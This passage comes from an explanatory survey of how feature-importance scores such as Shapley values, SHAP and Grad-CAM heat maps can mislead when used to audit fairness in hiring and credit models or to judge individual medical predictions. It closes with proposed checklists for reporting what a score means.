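The corrected model's output is unrelated to group, and it selects 50% of each group. The blind model scores the affected group 10 points lower on average and selects 16% of its members, compared with 50% of the others. The table shows what happens to an applicant from the affected group whose ability is 72 and whose test score is therefore 62.

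| | Corrected model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 72 | 62 |
| Decision | Hired | Rejected |
| Marginal Shapley value of group | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value of group | 2.1 | −2.5 |

The marginal score is 5 because this applicant gets a correction of 10 points and the average applicant gets 5. Group membership is a suppressor variable here, since the corrected model uses it only to remove an error from the test. An auditor who treated a nonzero marginal score as evidence of discrimination would flag the corrected model, which is fair, and clear the blind model, which is unfair. The conditional score is nonzero for both models, so an auditor who looked for nonzero conditional scores would flag both.

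A near-zero score can also accompany a large disparity in real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that trains a neural network on a developer's data and checks it for bias. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars, race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, but one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the rate of another. The paper attributes this to proxies, features that carry information about a protected attribute.

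Part of the disparity was already in the dataset. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that 15.3% of non-white people in the dataset have a high income, compared with 25.4% of white people, a ratio of 60%. Whether a model discriminates by reproducing such a difference depends on the regulator's definition of discrimination.

### Questions an audit could ask

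Researchers have turned several meanings of fairness into formal conditions. Below, $\hat Y = 1$ means the employer hires the applicant, and $Y = 1$ means the applicant is able enough.

| Question | Knowledge needed | Corrected model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are hiring rates equal? | Decisions and group membership | Yes | No |
| Are error rates equal? | The above, and who was able enough | Yes | No |
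| Would the same person get the same decision in the other group? | A causal model, including each person's background factors | Yes | No |
| Is there no direct effect of the group entry? | The function and realistic inputs | No | Yes |
| Is there no effect through the test? | How group membership affects the test | No | No |

Equal hiring rates, or demographic parity, means

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

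This condition is the easiest to check, and checking it requires no access to the model. Barach describes two rules that rely on selection rates and don't require an importance score. Under the American four-fifths rule, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Under the blind model, it is only 32%. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual independent audits that report selection rates and the ratios between them.

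Equal error rates, also known as separation or equalised odds, means that among people with the same actual outcome, group membership makes no difference to the decision:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = 1), \quad y = 0, 1$$

The corrected model makes no errors. The blind model hires every able applicant from the unaffected group but only 32% of those from the affected group. The employer would find this hard to discover from its own records, because everyone the blind model hires is able enough and the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

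The records of ability may also be biased. Suppose managers' ratings understate the affected group's performance by the same 10 points as the test. Measured against those ratings, the blind model makes no errors, while the corrected model hires 41% of the affected group's members who are rated unqualified. A regulator who trusted the ratings would again reach the wrong conclusion.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) lists a third condition, sufficiency, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group, and notes that a model generally can't satisfy all three at once. The corrected model satisfies all three, but only because the groups are equally able and it makes no errors. In most real cases, the regulator has to choose a condition before measuring anything.

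### The same applicant in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to a different group. Formally, for an applicant with attribute $a$ and other features $x$,

$$P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

for every decision $y$ and every other group $a'$. $U$ contains the background factors that group membership doesn't affect, which in this example means ability.

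To check the applicant with a test score of 62, the auditor first infers an ability of 72. The auditor then sets $A$ to 0 and recalculates the test score, which becomes 72. The corrected model's output stays at 72, since it was 62 + 10 and is now 72 + 0. The blind model's output rises from 62 to 72, and the applicant gets the job.

Changing only the entry for $A$ gives the opposite result. The corrected model's output falls to 62 and the blind model's stays the same. This compares the applicant with someone from the other group who also scored 62 but whose ability is only 62. Kusner and colleagues show that a model's outputs can differ in such a comparison even when the model is counterfactually fair.

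They also prove that, in linear examples like this one, a regression on both the test and the group is fair, while a regression on the test alone is not. When trained on accurate records of ability, the first regression recovers the corrected model exactly. The second multiplies the test score by 0.8, so the groups still end up 8 points apart. Deleting the protected attribute can therefore introduce unfairness. But if group membership or the test score itself affects the outcome the model predicts, the regression on both features is generally unfair too.

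This analysis requires the regulator to know that the test is biased. If the test were instead accurate and the groups really differed by 10 points in the ability the job requires, the test scores, group memberships and both models' scores would not change. But the correction would then make the output wrong by 10 points for one group. To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs independent evidence about ability or about how the test works.

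*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to decide which alternative worlds to consider. If an applicant had been of a different sex, their schooling, hobbies and previous jobs might also have been different, and the data don't determine which of these to change.

### Effects along particular paths

A regulator may object to some of the ways an attribute affects decisions and accept others. Kusner and colleagues discuss university admissions in which women apply more often to competitive courses and are therefore rejected more often. They consider this acceptable if the choice of course is free. If sex also affects admission directly, through discrimination, they object only to that direct effect. The causal graph can represent both routes, but deciding which is acceptable requires a moral or legal judgement.

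In the hiring example, let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the test scores a person would get as a member of the unaffected and the affected group. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = E[f(T_0, 1) - f(T_0, 0)], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[f(T_1, 0) - f(T_0, 0)]$$

The corrected model has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −10, which cancel. The blind model has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −10. If the regulator examined one path at a time, the corrected model would fail on both. It passes only when the regulator counts all the paths together. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains that the condition is then the same as counterfactual fairness.

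An observed difference can also include a spurious part, which arises when something else influences both the attribute and the outcome. In a numerical example from the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a direct effect lowers women's chances by 1/6 while a spurious effect raises them by 1/6. Comparing only the overall rates could hide the direct discrimination. When causal knowledge is incomplete, auditors may have to accept a range instead of an exact figure, as in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025).

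### Laws against using the attribute

The corrected model would probably be illegal in the United States if the groups were defined by race or sex. The *Civil Rights Act of 1991* bans employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or setting different pass marks, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The corrected model does this. The wording makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy, so the employer would do better to replace the test.

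Whether $f$ uses this feature can therefore matter regardless of the feature's effect. A nonzero marginal Shapley value shows that $f$ uses it, but a zero is inconclusive, as with the small regression tree. A simpler test is to change the feature's value and run the model again.

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) start from this test and call a decision biased if changing only the protected feature would change it. They cite earlier work proving that this happens exactly when every minimal sufficient set contains that feature. The corrected model hires anyone with a test score of 70 or more and rejects anyone below 60, whatever their group, so only decisions about people with scores in between are biased in this sense.

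Sonna and Grastien then show that the test is inadequate when there are proxies. In their credit data, no woman was both single and borrowing money for a car. Suppose one model approves single people who want a car loan, and another approves only the men among them. The models make the same decision about every applicant in the data, but only the second uses gender. A regulator concerned with outcomes should treat the two alike, while one enforcing a ban on using gender might not.

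They propose also counting an explanation as proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but covers only real people who share the same value of it. This criterion catches both loan models but would miss the blind hiring model, because people from both groups have test scores of 62. It could also flag a harmless rule that happened to cover only men in a small dataset. Their separate definition of fairness, equal treatment for equal aptitude, handles the hiring example better, but it requires knowing how the groups' observed features correspond. In this example, 62 in one group corresponds to 72 in the other.

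### Scores for a disparity instead of a prediction

Another approach is to change the quantity that the scores explain. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, apply Shapley's formula to the difference between two groups' average outputs. Their value function for a set of known features $S$ amounts to

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X_S, X'_{\bar S}) \mid A = 0\big] - E\big[f(X_S, X'_{\bar S}) \mid A = 1\big]$$

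where $X$ is a random person from the group in question and $X'$ is a random person from the whole population. With no known features, both averages are the same and the value is zero. With all features known, it is the full disparity, so the scores add up to

$$\sum_j \phi_j = E[f(X) \mid A = 0] - E[f(X) \mid A = 1]$$

For the blind model, the test gets a score of 10 and group membership gets 0, for a total of 10. For the corrected model, the test still gets 10 but group membership gets −10, for a total of 0. These scores are much more useful to a regulator than ordinary Shapley values because they show that the test is the source of the disparity and that the corrected model uses group membership to offset it.

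Begley and colleagues tried this on the Adult data with a model whose output didn't depend on sex at all. Its predictions matched those of the original model for more than 98% of people. The score for sex was zero, but the disparity had fallen only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the scores for marital status and relationship had risen. An auditor who looked only at the score for sex would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

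The scores' total is just the disparity, which anyone can calculate without Shapley values, and the individual scores don't show whether a contribution is justified. The test would get the same score of 10 if it accurately measured a real difference between the groups. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that dividing a disparity among features ignores how the features affect each other, and describes FACTS, a method that divides it among causal paths instead.

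The scores can also total zero when hiring rates are unequal. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the model adds them, and one group consists of everyone whose two values are equal. That group's outputs are 2 or −2, and the other group's are always 0. The average outputs are equal, so the total is zero, but with a pass mark of 1 the employer hires half of the first group and nobody from the second. Each feature's ordinary SHAP value is also unrelated to group, even though the output is not. If the scores explained the yes-or-no decisions instead of the outputs, their total would equal the gap in hiring rates.

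Amri-Jouidel and colleagues calculate each feature's contribution to each group's result separately, then subtract one group's from the other's. The separate contributions can matter for policy. If income raises acceptance rates for both men and women but helps men more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both groups' rates. If marital status helps men and harms women, reducing its role narrows the gap and raises the women's rate.

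They tested five related ways of dividing credit on the same census data and accepted the majority result, which was that age and weekly hours penalise women and marital status penalises men. Begley and colleagues, by contrast, found that marital status was a major contributor to a gap that favours men. The studies used different models and calculations, so both may be correct, but a regulator citing either result would have to say how it was obtained.

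### Audits based on explanations

Barach's audit tool examines one hiring decision at a time. It divides the features into merit features and protected features, counting close proxies for protected features as protected. It then sets the protected features to the values of the advantaged group, keeps the merit features fixed and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the tool flags the original decision.

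On the Adult data, with high income standing in for being hired, the size of the change in output identified decisions flagged as biased with an AUROC of 0.963. The share of total attribution from protected features had an AUROC of only 0.265, which is worse than chance. That share ignores how close an applicant is to the pass mark, so a large share may not affect the decision, while a small one may reverse it. The result is good evidence against using raw attribution shares to find affected decisions. The 0.963 is weaker evidence for using the size of the change, because the same recalculation determines both that size and whether the decision counts as biased.

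The tool would also get the hiring example wrong if the auditor listed the test as a merit feature. It would flag the corrected model's decisions about everyone in the affected group with an ability between 70 and 80, and it would flag nothing in the blind model. Barach acknowledges that correcting the flagged decisions brought selection rates closer together but didn't equalise them, because the merit features still carried information about the protected ones.

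In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with models that detect hate speech. They defined unfairness towards an individual as the change in the model's confidence when words such as "black" or "female" are replaced with words for another group. They then checked whether 16 variants of attribution methods gave those words high scores in the predictions that changed most.

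The best methods did fairly well. Of 4,000 predictions, the team flagged the half with the highest gradient-based scores for racial terms. The average change was 5.02 percentage points for flagged predictions and 0.09 for the rest. Methods that measure the effect of deleting a word also did well, which isn't surprising, since deleting a word and replacing it are similar tests. Asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased was less reliable.

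The scores were much worse at choosing the fairest of several models. No method consistently matched simply replacing the words in a sample of texts and measuring the change directly. For differences in error rates between groups, neither the scores nor fairness measurements on the sample predicted the models' ranking better than chance. A regulator comparing two hiring systems would face this kind of task, although results for hate speech may not carry over to hiring.

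Improving one kind of fairness could also worsen another. Adding training texts with the group terms swapped reduced one model's average unfairness towards individuals on race from 3.17 to 0.50. But the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88, and the disparity in false negative rates rose from 10.04 to 18.45. An auditor who looked only at the importance of racial terms could have missed these increases.

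Explanations may also be least accurate for the people an audit is supposed to protect. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), local approximations can fit a model less closely for minority groups because the data contains fewer similar examples. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that retraining can reverse the ranking of a proxy and a similarly important legitimate feature. An audited party can also deliberately mislead an audit that relies on importance scores.

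Regulators can avoid some of these problems by measuring disparities directly and using explanations to investigate them. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates the overall difference in prediction rates between groups and shows how it varies with features such as age or monthly income. If the difference were concentrated among older applicants, for example, the regulator would know to examine decisions about them first.

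## Clinicians judging a single prediction

A clinician usually has to judge one prediction about one patient, whereas a regulator can compare thousands of decisions. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chest X-ray for which a model puts the probability of pneumonia at 85%. A heat map colours each part of the X-ray according to its importance score. Suppose the brightest area is in the right lung. A radiologist might take this to mean that the output depends on that area, that the area contains the pneumonia, that the diagnosis is probably right, or that treating whatever is there would help the patient.

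### Four questions about one heat map

Each of these conclusions requires a different quantity.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Does the output depend on this area? | Local sensitivity: $\partial f(x)/\partial x_j$ for the pixels $j$ in the area |
| Does the area contain disease? | Association with the target: $P(Y=1 \mid X_R = x_R)$ compared with $P(Y=1)$ |
| Is this prediction likely to be right? | Calibrated reliability: $P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=0.85,\, G=g)$ |
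| Would treating the highlighted factor help? | Treatment effect: $E[O \mid do(T=1), x] - E[O \mid do(T=0), x]$ |

Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia, $x_R$ contains the pixels in the area, and $G$ is a group of similar patients, such as people of the same age at the same hospital. $T$ is 1 if the patient gets a treatment, and $O$ is an outcome such as survival. The model is calibrated for the group if 85 of every 100 similar patients with this output have pneumonia. Association is only a minimum requirement for answering the question about disease, since an area can be statistically associated with pneumonia without containing any.

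A heat map supplies at most the local sensitivity. A map of gradients does so exactly, but hospitals and researchers often use Grad-CAM, which works on the coarse grids of values $A^k$ that a network's last convolutional layer computes. Each grid records how strongly some visual pattern is present in each part of the image. The value of the map at position $(i, j)$ is

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

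where $m$ is the number of positions. The map therefore multiplies the strength of each pattern by its average effect on the output. Because negative totals become zero, a radiologist can't see which areas counted against pneumonia. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, also cite evidence that such maps don't necessarily highlight the areas with the most influence on the output.

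In a thought experiment from the same paper, every X-ray with a fracture has the letter "R" in a corner, every other X-ray has an "L", and a network relies entirely on these letters. An accurate heat map would highlight the letter because the output depends on it, even though that area contains no fracture and changing the letter wouldn't affect the bone. The network is always right on these images. At another hospital, where half of the images have an "R" and the letters are unrelated to fractures, it would be right half the time and produce the same heat maps. Researchers have found a real network that sometimes relied on such letters to detect pneumonia.

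### Heat maps compared with radiologists

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and co-workers compared seven heat-map methods with human experts at locating ten conditions that doctors often diagnose from chest X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The heat maps consistently did worse. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded the methods were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

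Wienholt and colleagues used the same dataset, in which radiologists have outlined the signs of each condition on 668 test images. They measured the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map lies inside the outline. The hit rate averaged 0.814 for a radiologist and 0.376 for Grad-CAM across the ten conditions.

The gap varied greatly between conditions. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM did as well as the radiologist (0.516 and 0.510). For an enlarged heart, Grad-CAM scored 0.376 and the radiologist 0.972. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that radiologists outline the whole heart, while a network may need only its edges to recognise that it is enlarged. A map that highlighted those edges could describe the network correctly and still miss the radiologist's outline.

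Their own network makes this point more strongly. It divides an X-ray into 64 squares, computes a separate output $z_i$ for each square and averages them:

$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

Each square therefore contributes exactly $z_i/64$ to the total, which the network then converts into a probability. The network distinguished sick from healthy patients about as well as a standard one (AUROC 0.907 versus 0.908). Although its scores follow directly from the calculation, its hit rate was only 0.485, which was still higher than Grad-CAM's. A low hit rate is therefore weak evidence that a heat map misdescribes the model, but much better evidence that radiologists shouldn't use the map to locate disease.

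The hit rate also covers only images in which the condition is present. A healthy patient's heat map has a brightest point too, and the radiologist doesn't know in advance whether a patient has the condition.

Some researchers read more into heat maps than their own measurements support. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (2025) calls its maps "compelling evidence" that the model has learned legitimate disease patterns. On average, the highlighted areas and the lesions that experts had outlined shared 8% of the area they covered together. If the two areas were equally large, about 15% of each would lie inside the other.

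### When a plausible heat map should raise confidence

Haufe and colleagues expect that a radiologist would be more likely to trust a cancer diagnosis based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. This added trust is reasonable only if feature-importance maps highlight such tissue more often for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

*PulmoX-Net* (2026), for example, leaves this open because clinicians reviewed heat maps only for chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly. They found that 95% of the 100 maps corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average.

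Suppose the model is right for 85% of patients, and let $q$ be the share of its wrong predictions that also come with a plausible map. After seeing a plausible map, the probability that the prediction is right is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.95}{0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times q}$$

If $q$ is 0.95, the result is 85%, so the map adds nothing. If $q$ is 0.40, the result is 93%, and the radiologist has good reason to be more confident. The review does not estimate $q$. A hospital could do so by having clinicians rate maps for correct and incorrect predictions without telling them which are which.

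A direct estimate of a prediction's reliability would often be more useful. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2026), a review of software that detects cancer of the gullet, recommends reporting explanations together with the model's uncertainty or letting the software decline to answer. It also recommends checking whether the explanations stay the same when the image changes slightly.

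### Features with a fixed meaning

Cinà and colleagues say the trouble with heat maps is that the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. Only a pattern of many pixels, such as the shape of a kidney, has a meaning. A systolic blood pressure of 180, by contrast, means something to a doctor whatever the patient's other values are. Cinà and colleagues call single inputs low-level features and patterns high-level features.

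An explanation has a "semantic match" if what a person sees in it is what it captures. Cinà and colleagues illustrate a failure with two heat maps published by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Both explain a model's classification of the same photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" seems convincing because it covers the dog's snout and a paw. The map for "transverse flute" looks almost identical, so the husky map is poor evidence that the model recognises dogs the way we do.

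With medical records, a clinician at least knows what each score refers to. Amsterdam University Medical Center uses a device called Pacmed Critical to predict problems after patients leave intensive care. The device lists the features that contribute most to a patient's risk. Giovanni Cinà was affiliated with Pacmed, the company behind it. If systolic blood pressure tops the list, the clinician can check whether the recorded value is correct and consider whether it is worrying. They might also know that the value is only a by-product of medication.

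The argument doesn't show that all scores for tabular data are adequate. For example, a particular combination of two kidney measurements is a high-level feature that can indicate a stage of kidney damage. Separate scores for the two measurements don't show a doctor whether the model has recognised that damage. Text and time series also fall between the two cases. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), physicians examined heat maps for a model that infers a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram. They couldn't identify any clinically meaningful part of the wave that the model consistently responded to.

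Cinà and colleagues are right that a familiar feature removes one source of confusion, but they also say that familiarity has nothing to do with how the software calculates the feature's importance or whether the result is sensible. A doctor who knows what carbohydrate intake is could still misread its score. In the diabetes example, that score was negative or zero for the same patient, depending on the value function.

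A clinician who recognizes a feature still can't tell from its score whether treating it would help the patient. Haufe and colleagues note that researchers have used explanations of models that predict death in intensive care to look for possible treatment targets, such as medications. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that explanation methods generally provide no evidence of treatment effects. A score describes how the model behaves, which has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. If high blood pressure gets a large score, a doctor would still need a clinical trial, or strong causal assumptions, to know whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would help.

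### A test for semantic match

Cinà and colleagues propose testing a person's reading of a heat map. Someone who thinks a map highlights an animal's tail should check whether all images with similar explanations have their tails highlighted, and whether all images with highlighted tails have similar explanations.

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose a procedure for measuring this. In their example, a clinician uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. Some heat maps highlight fat in the liver, a sign the clinician knows well, and the clinician may assume that the model has learned to detect it. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what we already believe.

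The clinician would first write the assumption as a rule of the form "if $A$, then $B$". $A$ could be that the image shows a fatty liver, and $B$ that at least 80% of the total importance falls inside an outline of the fat drawn by a radiologist. The validity of this rule $\theta$ is the share of relevant images that obey it:

$$\mathrm{val}(\theta) = P(B \mid A)$$

Validity depends heavily on the cutoff. A model that places 81% of the importance inside the outline in every image has a validity of 1, and one that places 79% there has a validity of 0. The procedure therefore also measures how much the explanations differ from a reference explanation $e_c$ that obeys the rule:

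$$\mathrm{MD} = \mathrm{median}_i\; d(e_i, e_c)$$

Here $d$ could be the difference between two images' shares of importance inside the outline. If the share is 90% in the reference image and 50% in another, $d$ is 0.4. A small median means that most explanations resemble the reference.

The last measure is the AUROC when these distances are used to predict which images obey the rule. It is less informative because the distances and the correct answers both come from the same explanations. In an experiment with artificial data, for example, the rule was that a certain feature should have a positive SHAP value, and the distance also compared SHAP values. An AUROC close to 1 is therefore unsurprising in that experiment and gives little information about the model.

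The test worked well when the team knew what it should find. They trained one language model on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence of a text, and another on questions whose answers were spread over the text. The first sentence consistently received around half of the importance in the biased model, compared with mostly around 10%, with more variation, in the other.

The results are harder to interpret when nobody knows how the model works. In one task, a network judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in the picture, and was right 91.5% of the time. The correct answer depends only on the red shape, the largest shape and the smallest, but these three together tended to get less than half of the importance. Cinà and colleagues consider this proof that the network relies on spurious correlations. That seems too strong, because a network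 has to examine the other shapes to find out which are largest and smallest. The conclusion also assumes that SHAP describes the network correctly, and they acknowledge that their whole procedure depends on such an assumption.

Even a successful test depends on how precisely the rule describes the concept. In one X-ray that Wienholt and colleagues examined, the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four types of heat map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. A rule that most of the importance should fall inside the chest would not have caught this mistake. A rule about tubes could have, but only if someone had thought of tubes beforehand.

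### Explanations for one patient or for many

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised medical explanations more broadly in a 2021 article. In the 2025 paper's summary, they accept that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but not that they help in judging a single prediction, because users too often can't tell whether the explanation of an individual case is sensible and fall back on intuition. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi has also argued in a talk that explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and find their flaws.

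Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. If a model highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose, a clinician may know enough to judge whether the output is sensible. Doctors already weigh conflicting evidence, for instance when a scan suggests an infection but blood tests don't. They might notice that the model treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless and report the problem. Checking individual cases this way could help uncover faults that affect many patients.

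This is a good argument for using scores to find errors, but a weaker one for using them to accept or reject a prediction. In the earlier example of a model that corrects blood pressure for age, a clinician who knew that the disease doesn't depend on age might reject a correct prediction because age had a high score. Haufe and colleagues add that models can use real patterns that medicine hasn't discovered yet. The physicians in the heartbeat study don't know how to tell a patient's sex from a recording, so their failure to recognise anything in the heat maps doesn't show that the maps were wrong.

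Cinà and colleagues also compare importance scores with p-values, which researchers often misunderstand but still use. They recommend training users rather than abandoning the scores. But as Bordt and colleagues pointed out, many importance scores lack an agreed interpretation, so anyone who trains doctors first has to specify what the scores from their software mean.

### What clinicians ask for

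*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Drawing on earlier research, it reports that AI experts tend to value transparency and traceability, while clinicians want explanations that support decisions and keep patients safe. Clinicians need explanations to be trustworthy, clinically relevant, actionable and consistent with medical knowledge.

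No single score can meet all these demands. "Trustworthy" could mean that the explanation describes the model accurately or that the prediction is reliable, and an explanation is medically actionable only if it includes information about the effects of treatment. Consistency with medical knowledge can also conflict with accuracy. If a network relies on a letter in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate explanation must cite that letter, even though this makes no medical sense.

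*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) suggests that physicians might prefer contrastive explanations, which name the most influential features and the values that would have led to a different result. These explanations resemble the way a doctor might reason about a diagnosis, so they could make it easier for the doctor to decide whether to agree with the model. Like the counterfactual explanations for loan applicants, they describe changes that would alter the model's output but not necessarily the patient's condition.

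### Experiments on clinicians' decisions

The most direct way to test whether explanations help clinicians is to compare their decisions with and without them. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, cutting errors from about 30 per 912 images to about one, and they took roughly 25% less time.

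The radiologists looked at every scan twice, and the heat maps always came second, so some of the improvement in accuracy and speed could come from the second look. A heat map also gives some indication of what the model has detected, so a plain arrow to the suspicious spot might have worked equally well. The maps located lesions unusually well in this study, with the brightest point inside the lesion in 91% of cases, so the result may not hold for software with less accurate maps. Ud Din and colleagues automatically rate studies with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

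Experiments also need to include wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave participants only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would improve their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025) gave radiographers and students both correct and incorrect AI feedback, but participants used their own devices and could not go back to earlier images during an examination, and their accuracy was lower than expected.

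Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a larger experiment with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the team randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Six of the nine came with AI predictions, some of them from models with deliberate, systematic biases.

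Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. With a biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not prevent this loss. The 4.4-point gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

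The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations were not misleading about the models, and a clinician who understood them could have ignored the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can expose a model's flaw without improving decisions. Better decisions also don't show that an explanation is correct, because a false but persuasive one can lead people to follow good advice. Haufe and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted an AI's recommendations whether or not they were right.

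The wider evidence gives little reason to expect heat maps to help clinicians much. In a review of 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues found that importance scores more often improved clinicians' perceptions of the software, while their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, clinicians did better with explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts. They consider this evidence methodologically fragile, and only 12 of the studies appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians.

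A further comparison group would help separate the content of a heat map from its persuasive effect. Some clinicians would see the correct prediction with its real heat map, and others the same prediction with a map from another patient. If both groups made equally good decisions, the real map's information about this patient would be unlikely to explain any improvement. Researchers would still have to test the map's accuracy separately, for example on models deliberately trained to rely on a known feature.

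## Proposed rules for stating what a score means

A medical paper might report that age was the most important feature in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Readers can't tell from that statement what the authors measured or what they compared it with. Researchers have proposed two kinds of rule to prevent this. One requires authors to report the choices behind a score, and the other requires them to define the problem formally before they choose a method.

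### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices: the value function, the reference (or baseline), the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The perturbation distribution determines which altered copies of the input a method such as LIME uses. The conservation rule determines what quantity a method such as LRP preserves from layer to layer. LRP preserves total relevance, so the scores add up to the output.

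Most methods involve only some of these choices. Sarpong and Commey turn them into a checklist of ten items, which we can apply to the claim about age. Suppose the model is the toy risk score from the beginning, 0.02 times age plus 0.10 times the number of pre-existing conditions. The 1,000 patients have an average age of 65 and an average of three conditions, with mean absolute deviations of 12 years and one condition.

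| Item | What authors report | Report for the claim about age |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and output explained | Risk score trained on hospital records; scores averaged over 1,000 patients |
| R2 | Definition of the features and any transformation of the scores | Age in years and number of conditions; absolute values |
| R3 | Baseline | The same 1,000 patients |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal |
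| R5 | Path or sampling design | Both orders of the two features |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Each patient's scores satisfy Shapley's four axioms; the averaged absolute values don't add up to a difference in output |
| R7 | Approximation error and random seeds | Exact calculation |
| R8 | Sanity check | After training on shuffled outcomes, both scores are close to zero |
| R9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Replacing each age with the average changes the risk score by 0.24 on average; a one-year error changes a patient's score for age by 0.02 |
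| R10 | Known failure modes | Age and conditions are correlated, so conditional scores would differ |

The importance scores are 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 for age and 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for conditions, so the claim is true under these choices. But if the baseline were a 65-year-old with no conditions, conditions would score 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and rank first. Averaging the signed scores instead of the absolute ones would give both features a score of zero, because the scores of patients above and below the average would cancel out.

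The checklist is therefore useful for comparing studies. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and define the features in the same way, then comparing value functions and baselines and measuring each method's calculation error. Researchers should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their score as the only correct one.

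A complete report can still leave a score unrelated to anyone's question. Sarpong and Commey want readers to be able to judge whether a score suits the user's question, but none of the ten items requires authors to state that question or the conclusions that the score permits. One of their two sample reports concerns a model of credit risk with 14 features. It gives the value function, the 1,000 reference records and even the correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. A refused applicant could read all of this without learning whether a higher income would help. (Nguyen's attribution contract for language models at least pairs each set of choices with a question.)

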